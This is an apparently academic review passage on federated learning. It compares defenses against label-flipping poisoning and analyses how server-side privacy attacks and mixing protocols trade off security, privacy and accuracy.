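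The choice of flips also made the first step easier on two of the three data sets. Dogs and cats are hard to tell apart, so their neurons probably have some of the largest gradients on CIFAR10 even without an attack. IMDB has only two classes, so the server has no choice to make. MNIST is the better test of whether the server can find the right neurons.

On MNIST, however, a defense was often hardly necessary. Jebreel and colleagues note that plain FedAvg performed well on iid MNIST, and results on non-iid MNIST were similar. With 10% attackers and non-iid data, FedAvg was slightly steadier than LFighter (0.12 against 0.15). With 40% attackers, it was steadier than the median and multi-Krum.

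### Flips across several classes

LFighter uses two neurons because it is designed for attacks with one source class and one target class. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, tested it against attackers who swapped the labels of all ten classes in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on). They used 100 participants on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR10, 40% of them attackers, and the same model types as the original tests. The table shows overall accuracy in percent, averaged over all rounds.

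| Rule | MNIST iid | MNIST non-iid | CIFAR10 iid | CIFAR10 non-iid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 51.9 | 54.0 | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| Median | 96.1 | 95.7 | 63.9 | 60.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 97.5 | 96.7 | 32.9 | 44.1 |
| FoolsGold | 0.4 | 3.6 | 70.1 | 56.0 |
| LFighter | 97.5 | 96.8 | 70.0 | 64.6 |
| AntiFLipper | 97.1 | 96.8 | 70.1 | 68.2 |

LFighter performed well, although it examined only two of the ten affected neurons. All the attackers made the same swaps, so they differed from honest participants in the same way at whichever two neurons the server chose.

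Attackers should be harder to stop if they split into groups that swap different labels. Suppose that three of 20 participants relabel dogs as cats and three others relabel trucks as cars. If the server selects the neurons for dog and cat, the truck flippers look honest, because changing a label from truck to car leaves the errors at those two neurons unchanged. The server can then remove at most the three dog flippers. In the next round it may select the neurons for truck and car instead, but then it accepts the dog flippers' updates again, because LFighter keeps no record of whom it removed. Rahman and colleagues did not test this, as all their attackers used the same swaps throughout.

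AntiFLipper, their own defense, does keep information from earlier rounds. Each participant runs the current shared model on its own data and reports the accuracy. The predictions of a mostly honest model often don't match flipped labels, so attackers report low accuracy. The server lowers a participant's trust score by an amount proportional to the square of its shortfall from the average, and permanently excludes anyone whose trust has been very low in six rounds. On non-iid CIFAR10, AntiFLipper had identified all eight attackers by round 18 without excluding any honest participants.

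This may explain AntiFLipper's lead of 3.6 points over LFighter on that benchmark, since LFighter has to pick the right group in all 100 rounds. But Rahman and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs, so part of the gap could be due to chance. AntiFLipper also depends on truthful accuracy reports. An attacker could falsely report an average accuracy, and Rahman and colleagues assume that protected software on each device prevents this. LFighter does not need such software because it uses only the updates.

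With AntiFLipper, the server also combined the updates faster, taking 48 milliseconds per round on non-iid CIFAR10, compared with 449 for LFighter and 712 for the median.

### The case for plain averaging

In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Peng, Li and colleagues argue that a server should sometimes use no defense at all. Their argument applies to attackers who falsify labels but otherwise train as instructed.

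Let $\delta$ be the attackers' share of the participants, $\bar g_H$ the average gradient of the honest participants and $\bar g_P$ that of the attackers. The plain average of everyone is $\bar g = (1-\delta)\bar g_H + \delta \bar g_P$, so its distance from the honest average is

$$\|\bar g - \bar g_H\| = \delta\,\|\bar g_P - \bar g_H\| \le \delta A$$

where $A$ is the largest distance between any attacker's gradient and the honest average. False labels cannot make $A$ arbitrarily large, because the error $p_i - y_i$ always lies between −1 and 1. Peng and colleagues prove this for a classifier with a single layer, and in their experiments $A$ also stayed bounded for larger networks.

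For a robust rule, the corresponding limit is $\rho\xi$, where $\rho$ depends on the rule and $\xi$ is the largest distance between one honest participant's gradient and the honest average, so $\xi$ measures how much the honest data differ. Peng and colleagues show that no rule can have a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ or 1, whichever is smaller. With 10% attackers, a robust rule can therefore guarantee an error of $0.125\,\xi$ at best, while plain averaging guarantees $0.1A$. The robust rule has the better guarantee when honest participants have similar data, because $\xi$ is then small, but plain averaging has the better guarantee when each participant holds a different class, because $\xi$ is then about as large as $A$.

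Peng and colleagues work out $\rho$ for the trimmed mean and two other rules but not for LFighter. They also prove that if $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, no rule without outside knowledge of who is honest can beat plain averaging by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This result applies to LFighter, but real data may not be the worst case, and LFighter uses the structure of the last layer, which they do not consider in the proof.

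They therefore tested LFighter too. One of ten participants was an attacker. In some runs it changed every label $b$ to $9-b$, and in others it changed every label to the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. With iid data, nearly all the rules did well, though plain averaging was noticeably worse for the single-layer classifier on MNIST. With moderately non-iid data, LFighter was among the best on both MNIST and CIFAR10. When each participant held one class, every rule gave lower accuracy than training without an attack, and plain averaging did best.

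That last test does not meet the conditions for which Jebreel and colleagues designed LFighter. They require fewer attackers than honest holders of the target class, and the test had one of each. HDBSCAN would treat nearly every participant as an outlier, because each held a class that nobody else held. If the server used k-means instead, it would lose at least one class whenever it discarded an honest participant. Removing the attacker would not have helped much, because the attacker held the only examples of its class. In the original one-class test, ten participants held the source class and ten held the target class, so LFighter could remove the attackers without losing any class.

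Peng and colleagues also varied how unevenly they distributed the MNIST digits. Plain averaging gradually overtook the robust rules as the distribution became more uneven. With the most uneven distribution, plain averaging was best whatever fraction of labels the attacker flipped, including zero, when a defense can only do harm.

These results are for a single attacker among ten participants. In tests by Rahman and colleagues with 40% attackers and moderately non-iid data, FedAvg was more than 13 points behind LFighter on CIFAR10 and more than 40 points behind on MNIST. Plain averaging is also safe only if attackers falsify labels but do not alter the parameters directly.

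## The conflict between detecting poison and hiding updates

FL-Defender and LFighter both examine each participant's last-layer gradients, so the server has to see every update. The server could search these updates for private information as well as false labels. In the lecture *Privacy and Security in Machine Learning*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) described a three-way conflict between security, privacy and accuracy. Defenses against poisoning need the server to see individual updates, but secure aggregation uses cryptography to give the server only their sum. Differential privacy adds random noise to the updates, which makes the model less accurate.

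Plain FedAvg avoids the conflict because it needs only the sum of the updates, while all the other rules the group tested need the individual updates. Where Peng and colleagues are right that plain averaging is the best rule, the server loses nothing by using secure aggregation.

### What an update reveals

Both defenses assume an honest server. Privacy research usually assumes a semi-honest one, which follows the procedure but tries to learn about participants' data. Neither defense protects participants from such a server.

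The simplest leak is in the last layer's biases. For one example, the gradient of neuron $i$'s bias is $p_i - y_i$. Over all of a participant's examples $x$, these add up to

$$\sum_x p_i(x) - N_i$$

where $N_i$ is the number of examples that the participant labels as class $i$. If there are none, the result is positive, so a negative result proves that the participant has examples of that class. Jebreel and colleagues suggest that LFighter's server use this sign to find out how the classes are distributed. If the classes are diagnoses, the server learns some of the diagnoses in a hospital's records. If the participant is a phone with its owner's health data, the server learns about one person.

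The size of the gradient can also reveal how many examples of each class a participant has. An untrained model with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so for a participant with 1,000 examples, the probabilities for one class add up to about 100. If the gradient for that class is −150, the participant has about 250 examples of it, since 100 − 250 = −150. The estimate is rough because the model changes during local training.

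A server can also try to recover the training examples themselves by gradient inversion. It starts with a random image and label, computes the gradient they would produce, and keeps adjusting them until that gradient resembles the participant's.

### The cost of noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an observer sees. A randomized procedure $F$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any data sets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

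$$\Pr[F(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[F(D_2) \in S] + \delta$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, one record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. With $\epsilon = 8$, the factor is almost 3,000. Domingo-Ferrer considers the guarantee strong for $\epsilon$ up to 1. He says Apple and Google use values such as 8 or 14, which he calls pointless.

A smaller $\epsilon$ requires more noise, and the values for successive rounds add up. If they are simply added, keeping the total at 1 over 100 rounds means using 0.01 per round, which requires 100 times as much noise per round as $\epsilon = 1$. Researchers have found tighter ways to calculate the total, but Domingo-Ferrer says that the values in the federated learning literature are too large to be safe and that accuracy still suffers significantly with 1,000 participants or fewer.

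Some defenses use noise against poisoning too. They limit the size of each parameter change and add noise to drown out a backdoor. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer point out that these methods were not designed to stop label flipping.

### Hiding the sender

The group first proposed leaving the updates exact but hiding who sent them. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues suggested this in their survey, and Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2021) worked out a protocol in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*. A participant encrypts its update so that only the server can read it, then gives it to another participant, who randomly either submits it or passes it on. Since no participant submits its own update, the server cannot reliably link successive updates from the same source.

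Participants are still accountable for bad updates. When the server reports one, other randomly assigned participants trace it back along the chain. Anyone who only forwarded it can prove this with the signed message they received it in, so the creator is penalized without the server learning who it is. A good update improves the reputation of its creator and of the first participant to forward it. Participants refuse to forward updates from those with much lower reputations than their own. The protocol is "co-utile", meaning that participants who want a good model and privacy do best by following it.

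LFighter would fit this system well because it evaluates each round separately. FL-Defender would not, because its running totals require the server to recognize participants from one round to the next.

In *Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that even when the server doesn't know who sent an update, it can still use the update for reconstruction and other privacy attacks. If it recovers a photograph of someone's face, for example, it may not need to know whose phone sent the update. The protocol's privacy proof also assumes that the server does not collude with participants. The first participant to forward an update knows who sent it, and the server can read it, so together they can link the data to its sender.

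### Mixing the updates

Fragmented federated learning, the group's second answer, hides the contents of updates as well. Participants pair up, and each pair secretly chooses about half the positions in the model at random. They swap their encrypted parameters at those positions and send the results to the server. Partners can't read each other's parameters because only the server can decrypt them.

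Here is an invented example with four parameters, in which the partners swap the second and third:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A's update | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Participant B's update | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| A sends | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| B sends | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Average, before or after | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The average stays the same because every number remains in its column. If the participants hold different amounts of data, each first multiplies its update by its number of examples, and the server later divides by the total.

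Swapping also spreads poison. If an attacker swaps with an honest participant, both mixed updates contain poisoned parameters, so $n$ attackers can taint $2n$ updates. If 20% of participants are attackers, up to 40% of the updates the server receives could be tainted. The attacker can send the mixed update as the protocol requires (strategy 1) or send a fully poisoned one instead (strategy 2). An attacker could also send the server a clean update and pass poisoned parameters only to partners, so that the partners get the blame.

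The server therefore scores each mixed update. It bases 80% of the score on the direction of the update's last-layer gradient compared with the median last-layer gradient, and 20% on the size of the whole update. The server subtracts the first quartile of all scores from this score and adds the result to the sender's reputation. It also reports the result to the sender, who adds it to a private rating of the partner. The server stops selecting participants whose reputation is in the lowest quarter, and participants refuse to swap with those they rate lowest.

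As in FL-Defender, participants below the quartile have no influence even if nobody attacks, so the model matches FedAvg's exactly only when the server trusts everyone fully. In FL-Defender, a participant with a long record can also end up with many times the influence of another honest participant. That does not happen here, because the weights level off at 1 above the quartile.

The private ratings work only if the same participants meet repeatedly. In the group's CIFAR10 test, each of 20 participants took part in about 50 of 100 rounds, enough to meet every possible partner two or three times. Among millions of phones, two participants would hardly ever meet twice.

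### Tests of the mixed updates

Jebreel and colleagues tested label flipping on iid data, where 20% of participants were attackers. On CIFAR10, the attackers relabeled cats as dogs. The other defenses processed unmixed updates. All figures are percentages.

| Method | CIFAR10: source-class accuracy | CIFAR10: attack success | IMDB: source-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 70.7 | 14.5 | 87.2 |
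| FedAvg | 53.8 | 29.3 | 63.6 |
| Median | 58.0 | 24.8 | 59.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 42.6 | 39.3 | 39.1 |
| FoolsGold | 67.4 | 16.6 | 86.9 |
| Fragmented, strategy 1 | 68.9 | 13.2 | 86.6 |
| Fragmented, strategy 2 | 68.8 | 15.0 | 86.2 |

Even with mixed updates, the server did about as well as FoolsGold did with the originals. Unlike FoolsGold, it also resisted attackers who added random noise to their updates. On CIFAR10, this attack left FoolsGold at 9.0% overall accuracy, about the level of random guessing, while the fragmented system reached at least 79.3%.

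Mixing took each participant at most 1.3 seconds of extra computing per round. This excludes the time to transmit data, and each participant has to send and receive six updates' worth of data instead of two. For the 59-megabyte image model, that is about 350 megabytes per round, which is a lot for a phone.

The group left backdoors and non-iid data, the more realistic case, to future work.

### What the privacy analysis leaves out

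Jebreel and colleagues prove that swapping partners do not learn each other's parameters. They also show that any particular set of $u$ parameters from a participant's update has only a $(1/2)^u$ chance of staying together in the participant's mixed update, or about one in a thousand for ten parameters. Otherwise, they argue that known attacks fail if the server applies them to a mixed update as though it came from one participant.

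They confirmed this with gradient inversion. The server recovered single images accurately and much of the information about batches of eight from ordinary gradients, but it got only noise from mixed gradients.

But a server could first add the two partners' mixed gradients. In the table above, the two rows that A and B send have the same sum as their original updates. When each participant computes a single gradient, as in this test, that sum is the gradient for both participants' images combined. If each participant had one image, the two images would be no better hidden than those in a batch of two. The server would have to work out who swapped with whom, but ten participants form only 45 possible pairs. It still would not know which image belonged to whom.

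None of the proofs covers a participant who colludes with the server. The server has both mixed updates, so if B tells it that the second and third parameters were swapped, it can swap them back and read A's original update in full. If a fifth of all partners do this, a participant who swaps with a random partner in each of 20 rounds has about a 99% chance of being exposed at least once. Bad ratings would not stop colluders, because they can send good updates. With secure aggregation of ten updates, by contrast, the server can isolate one by subtraction only if it knows the sum of the other nine.

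### Filtering encrypted updates

Jebreel and colleagues describe several systems by other researchers that try to detect poison without decrypting the updates. ShieldFL divides the work between two servers, which compute the cosine similarity of encrypted updates and filter out suspicious ones. This fails if the servers collude, and the encryption takes a lot of computation. BREA needs only one server. Each participant splits its update into pieces that reveal nothing individually and sends them to all the others, who use the pieces to compute the distances between updates. Each participant therefore has to send more data as the number of participants grows.

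SAFELearning uses secure aggregation within small random groups and checks the sum of each group's updates for poison. Larger groups hide honest participants' updates better but make attackers harder to detect.

Encrypted filtering could take much less computation if it used only the last layer. FL-Defender's scores require only the similarities between last-layer gradients, which in ResNet18 have about 5,000 parameters each. A cryptographic protocol could in principle compute just these similarities, and secure aggregation could then combine the weighted updates. This would still reveal to the server which participants have similar data, but not their gradients. AntiFLipper needs even less information, only the accuracy that each participant reports, but it relies on those reports being honest.

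Secure aggregation does not prevent every leak either, because the sum still depends on each update. Suppose the server knows what a participant's update would look like with and without a certain record, and the two versions differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters. If the other participants' total varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter, a single parameter reveals almost nothing. But across all million parameters, the two possibilities are ten standard deviations apart, so the server can easily tell whether the participant used the record. This is harder in practice, because real updates don't fit these assumptions so neatly and a server rarely knows both versions so precisely.

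### How dangerous are privacy attacks?

Domingo-Ferrer has come to doubt that most privacy attacks justify defenses that substantially reduce a model's accuracy. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), he argues that European rules treat releasing a trained model as almost as risky as releasing its training data. He believes this leads developers to accept unnecessary losses of accuracy.

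Much of his argument concerns membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a model's training data included a particular record. Suppose Alice finds that the data include someone with her neighbor Neil's age, job and postcode. Unless the data cover the whole population, this could be someone else, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is him. If the data do cover everyone, Alice already knew that Neil was included. She can then learn his income only if everyone who matches his description earns about the same.

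In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) examined 13 prominent attacks. They required each attack to be reliable, to need only a practical amount of computation, and to work on a model that has not memorized its training data and is nearly as accurate as the best available. No attack met all four conditions. They counted an attack as reliable if at least 95% of the records it flagged were really in the training data, assuming that one in ten candidate records was. Only 16 of the 61 combinations of attack and data set met that standard.

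This standard is much stricter than the usual test with equal numbers of members and non-members. One attack flagged 7.3% of members and 0.1% of non-members. With equal numbers, 98.6% of the flagged records were members. If only a tenth of the candidates are members, the figure drops to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.073}{0.1 \times 0.073 + 0.9 \times 0.001} \approx 89\%$$

However, an insurer or employer might well act on 89%, and plausible deniability would not help the person much. The review itself accepts that uncertain results can provide leads for investigation.

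The accuracy condition also excludes many models that people might train in practice. For CIFAR10 it requires about 94.5% accuracy, but the group's federated model reached only 80.8% without an attack, so no attack on it could have counted as a serious threat.

Other researchers are more worried about memorization. Domingo-Ferrer quotes a 2019 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, *The Secret Sharer*, which found that language models memorize some training data early on, that common methods against overfitting do not prevent this, and that only differential privacy eliminated the problem. Domingo-Ferrer replies that Carlini's team did not look for the best settings for the methods against overfitting, and that they tested with random sequences, which are unusual and therefore easy to detect. But he also writes that unusual records are the more sensitive ones, so testing with them is reasonable.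 The 2026 review also cites studies in which some records remained vulnerable even though the model had not overfitted.

A more basic limitation for federated learning is that the review covers only attackers who query a finished model, while a federated server sees each participant's parameters before averaging. In their work on fragmented updates, Jebreel and colleagues called attacks by the server much stronger than those by participants who see only the shared model.

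Domingo-Ferrer himself makes exceptions for federated learning. He accepts that a server can attempt gradient inversion, since it receives the gradients. He also accepts that inferring a general property of a participant's data can expose a person if all the data come from that person's phone. He doubts that a server could tell whether a reconstructed image is real without the original to compare it with. The server could at least check how well the image reproduces the gradient, though several images might fit about equally well.

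The group's successful reconstructions were also much easier than recovering individual images from a normal round of training, because they used only one or eight images. Each participant in the CIFAR10 test trained on 2,500 images three times before sending an update. Even in a normal round, though, the server can use the signs of the bias gradients to tell which classes a participant holds, without reconstructing anything.
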